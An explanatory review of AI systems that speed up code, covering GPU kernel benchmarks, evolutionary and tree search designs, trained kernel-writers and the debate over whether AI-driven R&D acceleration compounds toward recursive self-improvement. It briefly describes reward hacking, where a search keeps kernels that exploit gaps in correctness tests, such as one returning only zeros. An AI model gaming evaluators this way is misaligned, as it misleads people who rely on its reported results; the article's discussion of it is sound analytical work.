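# AI systems that optimise their own code: how large the speed-ups are, whether they hold up, and whether they compound

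## How a program is searched for speed and how the gain is measured

An AI system that optimises code combines a language model with an automatic test. The model rewrites a program, and the test checks whether the new version still gives the right answers and measures how long it takes to run. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have sped up programs for decades, but they follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. A language model can also try changes that no rule covers, such as using a different algorithm for the same job.

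Some of these programs train and run AI models. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to improve the algorithm that spreads a large model's work evenly across GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Within a few hours, and for no more than several tens of dollars, the system found a version that ran 5.0 times as fast as the best one they knew of. That figure measures only the speed of the balancing algorithm, not how much sooner the model answers its users. It also doesn't show whether a system that can speed up AI software will go on to do so faster and faster.

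### The propose-test-keep loop

The search starts from a working program, the baseline, whose running time later versions must beat. A language model receives the program, a description of the task and often the results of earlier attempts, and writes a changed version, called a candidate. An evaluator, which is an ordinary test program, compiles the candidate, runs it on test inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. The system rejects an incorrect candidate but usually returns the error messages to the model. If the candidate is correct, the evaluator times it, and the system keeps it if it is faster than the best version so far. The process repeats until a candidate is fast enough, the budget runs out or a person stops the search.

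*Xe-Forge* (2026), a paper on a system for Intel's GPUs, describes this kind of loop as the core pattern shared by current kernel-writing systems. The systems differ in the details. The agent in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) begins each round by running a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. It then changes only one category of optimisation before testing again, which makes it easier to trace a gain to its cause. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system, keeps a varied collection of good candidates instead of only the fastest.

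Asking a model for the same program many times makes it more likely to produce a fast one. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to write 100 short GPU programs. It beat the baseline on 4% of them with one try each and on 37% with 100 tries each, counting a program if any try succeeded. Feedback also helps models that can use it. DeepSeek-R1 went from 36% on a single try to 72% after ten rounds in which it saw its errors and timings. Both models are now old, but the results show why almost nobody asks for a fast program only once.

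Running time suits this loop because a computer can measure it easily and nobody has to judge whether the result is good. Cheng and colleagues add that a change made for speed usually leaves a program's purpose alone, so checking correctness is often simple. For example, a load balancer must still assign every task. The code being revised also tends to be short enough for a person to read. Where the real system is slow or expensive to run, researchers can often use a simulator instead, although Cheng and colleagues concede that it is hard to build a simulator of an operating system or a database that is faithful and takes little compute to run.

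A program that runs in a millisecond can be timed a hundred times in a fraction of a second, but a database can take much longer to measure. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) points out that testing a database under different workloads, thread counts and failure conditions can make one round take hours and a whole search take weeks.

The test for correctness is weaker than the test for speed. No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, so evaluators try a sample. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a small sample misses by running 100 generated programs on five random inputs and then on 100. The 50 that passed all five also passed all 100, and the 19 that produced wrong values failed every time. Five inputs therefore seem to be enough to catch ordinary mistakes. But a search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep a program that exploits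 a gap in the test. Raising the score without doing what the score is meant to measure is called reward hacking, and it is the main reason to check how sound an evaluator is before believing its timings.

### Kernels, and what they have to beat

Much of this work concerns GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU; as Modal's *What is a CUDA Kernel?* explains, the main program launches it once and a large number of threads then execute it, generally at the same time. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

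Matrix multiplication is the operation that matters most. A neural network layer stores what it has learned in a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, and multiplies its input by that matrix. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix as 2MNK, so multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes about 1.1 trillion. At that size, the chip's arithmetic units limit the speed. If one dimension shrinks to 128, the V100 chip in the guide's example spends its time waiting for data from memory, so a faster kernel has to move less data rather than do less arithmetic.

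The other large item is attention, the step in which a transformer, the design behind most language models, relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others in the text. Attention also consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but because it pairs tokens with one another, the arithmetic it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The operation counts in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* imply that, for a model of typical proportions, attention needs T/(8D) times as much arithmetic as all the other matrix multiplications together, where T is the number of tokens and D is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). In a model of width 8,192, the two amounts are equal at about 65,000 tokens.

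Matrix multiplication and attention take up most of a language model's running time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) profiled two language models, with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters, on NVIDIA A100 chips. The two operations took 80% to 86% of the running time when the models were generating text, and 64% when the smaller model was being trained.

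A generated kernel is usually measured against an existing one. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a Python library. In its default mode, called Eager, PyTorch runs operations one at a time, calling a ready-made kernel for each. For matrix multiplication on NVIDIA hardware, that kernel comes from NVIDIA's own library, cuBLAS, which holds many tuned versions and picks one to fit the sizes of the matrices. PyTorch also has a compiler, torch.compile, which examines the whole sequence of operations before running it and merges, or fuses, some of them. Fusion saves time because separate kernels write each intermediate result to the GPU's slow main memory and read it back, while a fused kernel can keep it in the small, fast memory on the chip.

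"Twice as fast as PyTorch" can mean different things, depending on whether PyTorch runs in Eager mode or compiled. Agarwal and colleagues timed a table row lookup, a common operation in recommendation systems, at 0.182 milliseconds in Eager mode and 0.044 after compilation. A candidate that needed 0.091 milliseconds would be twice as fast as Eager mode but less than half as fast as the compiled version. On very small operations, the compiler's overhead can make it slower than Eager mode. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare every candidate with the fastest of three baselines. This is sensible, but not every study does it.

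### KernelBench

The standard test for kernel-writing models is KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford published in February 2025. It contains 250 tasks, each of which gives a model PyTorch code to replace with something faster. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which can run faster when fused. Level 3 has 50 complete networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

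The evaluator runs the original program and the candidate on five sets of random numbers and checks that their outputs match within a tolerance. It cannot require identical outputs, because computers round their results and a faster program may add the same numbers in a different order. At launch the tolerance was 0.01, which *KernelBench*, the Scaling Intelligence Lab's introduction to its benchmark, calls generous. The version that Agarwal and colleagues examined tightens it to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and leaves it at 0.01 for 16-bit ones. For timing, the original procedure ran each program three times to warm up the chip, then averaged the times of 100 more runs, which varied by less than 3%. The input sizes are fixed, so a kernel can pass even if it works only for those sizes. The group chose this deliberately because it wanted to study cheap, specialised kernels.

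The score combines correctness with speed:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline) ÷ (number of tasks)

Suppose a model writes kernels for ten tasks. Eight are correct, and five of those run faster than the baseline, including two that run more than twice as fast. Then fast_1 is 0.5, fast_2 is 0.2, and fast_0, the share of kernels that are correct regardless of speed, is 0.8.

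In early 2025 the best model had a fast_1 of 12% on level 1, measured against PyTorch Eager. In 2026 Agarwal and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 60 of the 100 level 1 tasks and excluded four that a kernel returning only zeros could pass. Of the remaining 56, the model got 91.1% right and beat the fastest of the three baselines on 22, or 39.3%. The two results used different chips and baselines, so they are not directly comparable, but the increase is far too large for those differences to explain.

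In one early success, a generated kernel multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, 13 times as fast as the PyTorch code. The PyTorch code built the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and did a full matrix multiplication, while the kernel only scaled each row by the matching diagonal entry. The speed-up was real, but it owed at least as much to the wasteful baseline as to the kernel's clever design.

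### From ratios to time saved

A speed-up is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's. If the baseline takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speed-up is 2×. A speed-up below 1× means the candidate is slower.

The ordinary average of such ratios can mislead. Suppose a system halves the running time of one task (2×) and doubles that of another (0.5×). The average is 1.25×, which suggests that the candidate programs are faster than the baseline. But if the candidate's times are divided by the baseline's instead, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 suggests that the baseline is faster. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, avoids this contradiction. In this example it is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 in both directions. It also gives less weight to unusually large speed-ups. Nine tasks at 1× and one at 13× have an ordinary average of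 2.2× and a geometric mean of about 1.3×.

Neither kind of average reveals how much time a whole job saves, because both count a task that runs for a microsecond as heavily as one that runs all day. For that one needs Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Let a part of the job take a share s of the total running time, and let σ be the speed-up of that part. The part used to take s and now takes s/σ, so

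time saved = s(1 − 1/σ)

as a share of the original total. If a part takes 5% of the time and becomes twice as fast, the job saves 0.05 × (1 − 1/2), or 2.5%. If that part became a thousand times as fast, the job would still save just under 5%, and no kernel, however good, can save more. Expressed as an end-to-end speed-up, meaning the speed-up of the whole job, the 2.5% saving is about 1.026× and the ceiling about 1.053×.

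When several parts improve, their savings add up, provided that the parts run one after another. If two parts run at the same time, speeding up the shorter one may save nothing. The law also helps in choosing which part to optimise. A 1.2× speed-up on a part that takes 60% of the total time saves 10%, while a 10× speed-up on a part that takes 5% saves only 4.5%. *AutoKernel* (2026), a system that optimises the kernels of a whole model, profiles the model first and uses this calculation to decide which kernel to work on next. Benchmarks like KernelBench provide σ, but s has to be measured on a real workload.

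### Three things that "its own code" can mean

When people say an AI system improves its own code, they may mean the programs that train and serve the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and it needs kernels, schedulers and other software to run. If an AI system rewrites that software well, the same calculations finish sooner and cost less. The model's answers stay the same apart from rounding, so it is no more capable than before.

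The phrase can also refer to the harness, the code around a language model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls changes to the harness the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the agent can read and edit that code directly. An inner loop then improves the program for some task, and an outer loop improves the agent that runs the inner loop. Most such systems leave the model's weights unchanged; *SIA* (2026) updates both the harness and the weights, and presents this as its departure from earlier work. A new harness can make an agent better at its tasks with no change to the model, but not necessarily better at writing harnesses. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the mechanism that proposes and selects changes as a separate component, the improver,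 and warns that agents can keep getting better while the improver stays the same.

The "code" may instead be the successor model. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments for the next generation of models, while people still set the research priorities. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements, though AISI notes that the term often refers more narrowly to AI development with no human intervention.

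Almost all measured speed-ups are in training and serving software. Experiments on harnesses usually report how many tasks an agent solves, and only a few also test whether the agent has become better at making improvements. The evidence on successor models is even less direct. A faster kernel makes the next model cheaper to train, but what that model can do also depends on its data, training method and size. The propose-test-keep loop is also very slow when each candidate is a model that must be trained before it can be tested.

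## How the search systems work

### Before language models

Engineers used the propose-test-keep loop long before language models existed. In the 1980s, researchers built superoptimisers, programs that look for the fastest sequence of machine instructions for a given calculation. The simplest kind tries every sequence, which works only for very short programs, because a machine with 50 instructions allows about 312 million sequences of five instructions and about 10^17 sequences of ten. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lists later shortcuts, including random sampling and reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its successes.

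Developers of numerical libraries searched a smaller space. They wrote the algorithm themselves and left only a few numbers open, such as how large a block of a matrix to process at a time, which a program set by timing the alternatives on each machine. ATLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic, and FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms, both worked this way by about 2000. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence that systematic search can match code tuned by hand.

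Genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, maintains a pool of programs, alters them at random or splices pieces of two together, and keeps the variants that score best. People have to write the rules for these changes, and the rules usually don't depend on what the code is for, so a random change often breaks it.

Google DeepMind then used trained neural networks to guide the search. AlphaTensor (2022) looked for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev (2023) built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. Each was made for a narrow kind of problem. FunSearch, also from 2023, was more general because a language model wrote the code changes. But it could evolve only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model.

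A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so the changes it proposes tend to make sense. If a loop keeps fetching the same number from slow memory, the model can suggest storing it in faster memory and adjust the surrounding lines to match. Nobody has to list the permitted changes in advance, which Novikov and colleagues consider the main advantage over genetic programming.

### AlphaEvolve step by step

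AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends FunSearch from one function to whole files of code in any programming language. It typically needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions.

The user supplies a complete program and an evaluator, and puts special comments around the only parts that the system may change. The starting code can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. Limiting what the system may change can also protect correctness. For a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models, the engineers let AlphaEvolve change only the rule for cutting the matrices into tiles. A bad rule could make the kernel slow but couldn't change the calculation, and the best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average.

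**Building the prompt.** The system picks one earlier program from its database to improve, called the parent, and several others as inspiration. The prompt includes their code and scores, the user's instructions, and any background material, such as equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve can also ask the model to suggest better instructions, which it keeps in a second database and improves in the same way as the programs. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the prompt in the commercial version includes only the marked code unless the user asks for the rest, and background material of more than 200,000 tokens makes the model's suggestions worse.

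**Writing the edit.** The model normally returns a diff, which is a list of changes, each giving a passage of the old code and its replacement. For very short programs, the user can have the model write out the whole program instead.

**Mixing models.** The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is faster, so it produced more candidates, while the more capable Pro occasionally contributed a better idea.

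Each candidate program first goes through a small, quick test that catches broken programs, and only those that do well go on to harder tests. This matters when testing takes a lot of computing, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. An evaluator can also return several scores, and they found that optimising for several often improved the one they cared about. They suspect that programs that are good in different ways give the model more varied examples to draw on.

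**Storing the results.** If the system always built on its fastest program, the candidates would soon look alike. Novikov and colleagues say only that the database draws on two older ideas for preventing this, MAP-Elites and islands. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features other than their score and keeps the best one in each cell. A slow program can therefore survive if nothing else in its cell is faster. Islands are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

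The whole loop is short:

```
database = {starting program and its scores}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, inspirations = pick programs from database
    prompt    = task + parent + inspirations + their scores
    diff      = language_model(prompt)
    candidate = apply diff to parent
    scores    = evaluator(candidate)
    store candidate and scores in database
return the best program in database
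```

In practice many copies of this loop run at once, so that the models keep writing while the evaluators work.

### One kernel through two generations

In an invented example, a kernel applies softmax to every row of a large matrix, turning each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. The baseline kernel reads each row from the GPU's main memory three times and takes 140 microseconds. The grid has two cells, one for kernels that read the row from main memory repeatedly and one for kernels that hold it in the small, fast memory on the chip.

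In the first generation the model writes three candidates:

| Candidate | Change | Result | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads four numbers at a time | Correct, 125 microseconds | 1.12× |
| B | Holds the row on the chip, but some threads start the next step too early | Wrong answers in the small test | none |
| C | Holds the row on the chip and makes the threads wait for one another | Correct, 150 microseconds | 0.93× |

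Candidate A replaces the baseline in the first cell. Candidate B fails the small test, so the evaluator never times it. Candidate C is slower than the baseline because it fetches numbers one by one with too few threads. The database still keeps it because it is the only correct kernel in the second cell.

In the second generation, the system picks C as the parent and shows A to the model as inspiration. The model keeps C's use of on-chip memory and adds A's wider reads. The new kernel takes 80 microseconds, a speed-up of 1.75×, and replaces C. A search that kept only the fastest program would have thrown C away after the first generation.

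Real searches run much longer. AlphaEvolve improved a search program through 15 successive changes to get its best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

### Which parts of AlphaEvolve matter

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two mathematical tasks. An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system does without it. One task was finding matrix multiplication methods that need fewer multiplications. The other involved kissing numbers, which count how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

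Five reduced versions of the system were tested on the matrix task. The first always showed the model the starting program, so it could never build on earlier candidates. The second left out the background material, the third stopped improving the instructions, the fourth let the model edit only one function, and the fifth used only a small model. Only the first two were tested on the kissing-number task. Every reduced version did worse than the full system, averaged over three runs.

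The results are published as curves without numerical values, so the size of each effect is hard to judge. Neither task involves making a kernel faster. The ablations also omit an obvious alternative, a search that builds on earlier candidates without a grid, islands or a large database, for example by repeatedly revising one program. They therefore show that reusing earlier work helps, but not that doing so requires an elaborate system.

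### Later designs: trees, plans and a grid for kernels

Other groups soon wrote open versions of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve follows the original closely, with islands and a MAP-Elites grid. ShinkaEvolve adds a check that rejects candidates too similar to earlier ones, to save evaluations. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a third open system, which did better than both on six of nine problems under matched budgets. Later designs differ more from AlphaEvolve, and each is meant to fix a particular weakness.

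AIDE, which Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, arranges programs in a tree. It starts with several drafts and makes each new program by improving or repairing an earlier one. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this search as greedy because it always extends the best program so far. The tree records how each program came about, but a greedy search can use its whole budget on a branch where little further improvement is possible. A later system, AIDE², rewrites the search code itself.

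Du, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExplore*, apply tree search to GPU kernels and use a less greedy rule. Their system gives each branch the score

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the value of the branch so far, N is the number of visits to its parent, n is the number of visits to the branch itself, and c sets how much weight to give to neglected branches. Suppose c is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits. A branch with a value of 2.0 and ten visits scores about 2.5, while one with a value of 1.8 and only two visits scores about 3.0, so the search tries the second. A similar score decides when to start a new branch.

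AdaExplore also alternates between small edits and complete restructuring. In one run, the first kernel reached 0.70× and a small edit raised it to 0.85×. Restructuring then raised it to 1.91×, and a few more small edits to 2.42×. A second restructuring brought it to 3.61×, after which two small edits added only 0.12×. Restructuring produced the largest gains in that run, but removing small edits did more harm on average. Without them, the average speed-up on KernelBench's level 2 tasks fell from 2.63× to 2.35×. Without restructuring it fell only to 2.60×, perhaps because the branches already supplied enough variety.

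*K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a good idea can fail because of a bad first attempt at coding it. A language model keeps a list of ideas, each attached to an existing kernel and rated from 0 to 1 for promise. The system takes the highest-rated idea and writes one version after another until seven in a row bring no improvement. Only then can the model revise the list by adding ideas, deleting them or changing their ratings. A syntax error therefore uses up one attempt but doesn't cause the system to abandon the idea.

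One search was for a faster version of a kernel that DeepSeek-V3 uses for attention when generating text. The model running the search started with three ideas and prioritised processing several attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) together, because they share data. At the 42nd evaluation it deleted a second idea, which was to split the text among many groups of threads, but it then added a version of that idea to the kernel that combined the heads. The search produced its best kernel at the 102nd evaluation.

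Cao and colleagues compared K-Search with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on four kernels from FlashInfer, an expert-written library for running language models. Each system used Gemini 3 Pro and had 120 evaluations per kernel. On a scale where 100 means as fast as the library and 50 means half as fast, K-Search averaged 56.1, OpenEvolve 26.7 and ShinkaEvolve 25.4. K-Search did better in a public competition to speed up a step in protein-structure prediction, where its kernel took 1,030 microseconds and the fastest earlier entry took 1,074.

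KernelFoundry, built at Intel, keeps AlphaEvolve's evolutionary approach but bases the grid on properties specific to kernels. It rates each kernel from 0 to 3 on how it uses memory, how far its algorithm departs from the PyTorch original, and how its threads coordinate, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. A program assigns the ratings by looking for known patterns in the code. The system also records which moves across the grid have worked and turns them into advice for the next prompt, such as storing a tile of the matrix on the chip.

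To decide which kernel keeps a cell, Wiedemann and colleagues use this score:

- 0 if the kernel does not compile
- 0.1 if it compiles but gives wrong answers
- 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, speed-up ÷ target) if it is correct

The default target is a 2× speed-up. A correct kernel at 1× scores 0.75 and one at 2× scores 1. A kernel at 5× also scores 1, so users who hope for more than 2× have to raise the target.

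KernelFoundry's geometric mean speed-up on 20 level 2 tasks from KernelBench was 1.66× after ten rounds, against 1.20× for OpenEvolve. After 40 rounds the figures were 2.12× and 1.78×, although KernelFoundry's result includes an extra step that tunes numerical settings. KernelFoundry's design seems to help most in the early rounds. But the two systems differ in their prompts and advice as well as their grids, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the grid contributes.

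### Training a model to write kernels

All of these systems leave the language model unchanged. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, instead used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to write kernels for 180 KernelBench tasks. For each task, the model produced 16 separate chains of four attempts, and after each attempt it saw the results of compiling, testing and timing its kernel.

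A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed-up. If the reward for an attempt depended only on its own score, the model would learn to avoid risky changes that pay off later. Each attempt therefore also earns part of the scores that follow it:

reward = s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.16s₃ + ...

where s₁ is the attempt's own score and s₂ and s₃ are those of the next two. Suppose the first kernel in a chain is wrong, the second is correct at 0.5× and the third is correct at 2×. Their scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3, so the first attempt earns 0 + 0.32 + 0.37, or about 0.69, for leading to the others. Training then makes the model more likely to write attempts that earn more than the average for the same task.

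Baronio and colleagues tested the trained model, Kevin, on 100 other tasks with 16 chains of eight attempts each. The share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The average speed-up over PyTorch Eager, counting a failed task as 0, rose from 0.53× to 1.10×. A version trained on single attempts also solved 82% of the tasks but averaged only 0.85×, so learning from several attempts in a row made the kernels faster but did not increase the share of tasks solved.

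### What each design asks for

| System | Candidates per problem | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands | A program with marked regions, an evaluator and optional background |
| AIDE, as rebuilt by Xu and colleagues | 47 | A problem statement and test cases |
| K-Search | 120 in the main tests | A PyTorch version, instructions and an evaluator, sometimes with a starting kernel |
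| KernelFoundry | 10 to 40 rounds, several candidates in each | PyTorch code, a description or an existing kernel, with tests |
| Kevin | 128, after about 20,000 in training | PyTorch code |

These figures come from different tasks, so they only roughly show how much each system searches. Kevin is trained only once, whereas the other systems start each problem from scratch unless someone gives them their earlier findings.

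Where researchers report the cost of a search, it is low. KernelFoundry costs about $5.70 per kernel. Xu and colleagues spent about $4.50 on model use for each programming-contest problem they gave to AIDE. An expert's time would cost far more, but these searches still need people to define the problem. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users supply code that already works and measures of what counts as better. Getting those measures right can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

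### Elaborate search against simple search

A fair test of these designs has to give each one the same budget. Researchers disagree about how to measure that budget, but most count candidate programs. An evolutionary system includes earlier programs in its prompts, so each of its candidates uses more tokens than one written from the task description alone. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that evolutionary candidates used almost six times as many tokens on average, so comparing equal numbers of candidates gives evolution a much larger token budget.

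A reanalysis of 600 runs of three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, compared them with independent sampling on five tasks in mathematics and computer systems. With equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn triangle problem, a geometry problem where a good solution leaves room for many further improvements. The test somewhat favours sampling, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had almost stopped.

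*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A slightly more complex method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

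The wording of the problem mattered more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues removed expert hints from ShinkaEvolve's prompt for packing circles into a square, it found the best known answer in only one run out of three, rather than all three. On another problem, where lower scores are better and the earlier record was 0.3523, every method reached 0.3521. After the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered more kinds of solution, every method reached 0.3482. The people who set up a search system may therefore deserve much of the credit for its results.

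Independent sampling never revises a program, but another simple alternative does. Xu and colleagues gave several methods 600,000 tokens each on 40 programming-contest problems, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best method was to write a program, revise it up to five times using the test results, and then start afresh. It scored 1,560 points on the contest's scale, against 1,426 for independent sampling, 1,429 for AIDE and 1,402 for the researchers' own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve. In a separate batch, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points less than the revision method.

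Old programs took up almost half of each prompt in the ShinkaEvolve version, so the budget covered only 27 candidates per problem, compared with 54 for plain revision. Even with twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve stayed 108 points behind FlashEvolve, the researchers' own revision method. Revision's lead over independent sampling is less certain, because it was too small to be conclusive on two other sets of problems. The budget was only about $4 per problem, so a large collection of programs might still be worthwhile in a much longer search.

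None of these tests involved GPU kernels. The closest comparison for kernels is from Du and colleagues, who gave each of four methods 50 steps per task, the same small model (GPT-5-mini) and the same notes on common coding mistakes. The table shows average speed-ups over PyTorch Eager, with individual results capped at 10×.

| Method | Level 2: short sequences of operations | Level 3: whole networks |
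|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2.12× | 1.11× |
| Revising one kernel | 2.59× | 1.16× |
| OpenEvolve | 1.91× | 1.47× |
| AdaExplore's tree search | 2.63× | 1.56× |

On level 2, revising a single kernel did almost as well as tree search and much better than OpenEvolve. On level 3, OpenEvolve and tree search both did clearly better than revision. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because a whole network can be structured in more ways, and small revisions tend to stay close to the first structure chosen. Without the notes, revision did better on level 3, at 1.29×, but still fell short of OpenEvolve. Each method had the same number of steps, but OpenEvolve may have used more tokens.

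Kevin's results also favour revision over sampling. With 128 kernels per task, 16 chains of eight attempts averaged a speed-up of 1.10×, while 128 separate attempts averaged 0.65×. The untrained model also did better with chains, averaging 0.53× rather than 0.42×. There is therefore good evidence that a model writing kernels should see its results and try again. The case for adding a search tree or a population of programs is strongest when the task is large enough to have several different solutions.

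The search systems can also be compared with general coding agents, which decide for themselves what to read, edit and run. Xu and colleagues list published scores for one such agent, OpenHands, on ten of their contest problems. It scored 859 and 903 points with two models, at $2 to $3 per problem. Even independent sampling with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,381, but OpenHands used older models, so the gap may have little to do with how the agent searches.

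## Three views of what the speed-ups show

AI companies and researchers disagree about what these speed-ups show. Some think AI already makes its own development faster and that the gains compound. Others think much of the reported gain comes from weak baselines and flawed tests, and that little of it reaches the systems people use. A middle group accepts the gains but expects them to level off, because computing power, experiments, checking and human judgement don't speed up with the code. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out where experts at a July 2025 workshop agreed and disagreed about how far AI could automate AI research. Much of the disputed evidence is newer than that workshop.

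### The gains are real and they compound

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes the case at length. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

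None of this shows compounding yet. Anthropic's case for compounding starts from the claim that AI research rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Designs like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that it says Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, people could spend most of their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic says this conservative reading "still implies compounding acceleration".

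That last step is doubtful. If choosing problems takes 5% of a researcher's time and Claude does everything else instantly, the researcher can do at most 20 times as much work. That limit holds unless AI takes over some of the choosing too. Anthropic thinks it might, since models have picked up other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls because returns to scale run out, good judgement requires a new kind of model, or chip factories and power grids can't expand fast enough. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since every ability it can measure has so far kept improving.

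Efficiency gains could instead keep compounding while people still set research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this will probably happen, and that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more.

Or AI systems could design and build their own successors, which Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement. The pace of progress would depend on how much computing power the systems had and how quickly they found ways to use it more efficiently. Anthropic says AI has not reached this point and might never reach it, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

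The best evidence that development has sped up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

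The doubling is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3× to 3×, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× if it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers all kinds of AI assistance, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of faster code.

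Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further. She thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. The company meets this threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

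METR's estimate fits either a one-time doubling of the pace of progress or a pace that keeps doubling, so it does not show that the speed-ups compound. With a one-time doubling, three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubled in the first year and again in each of the next two, those three years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, has made similar claims with less detail. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November 2026, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

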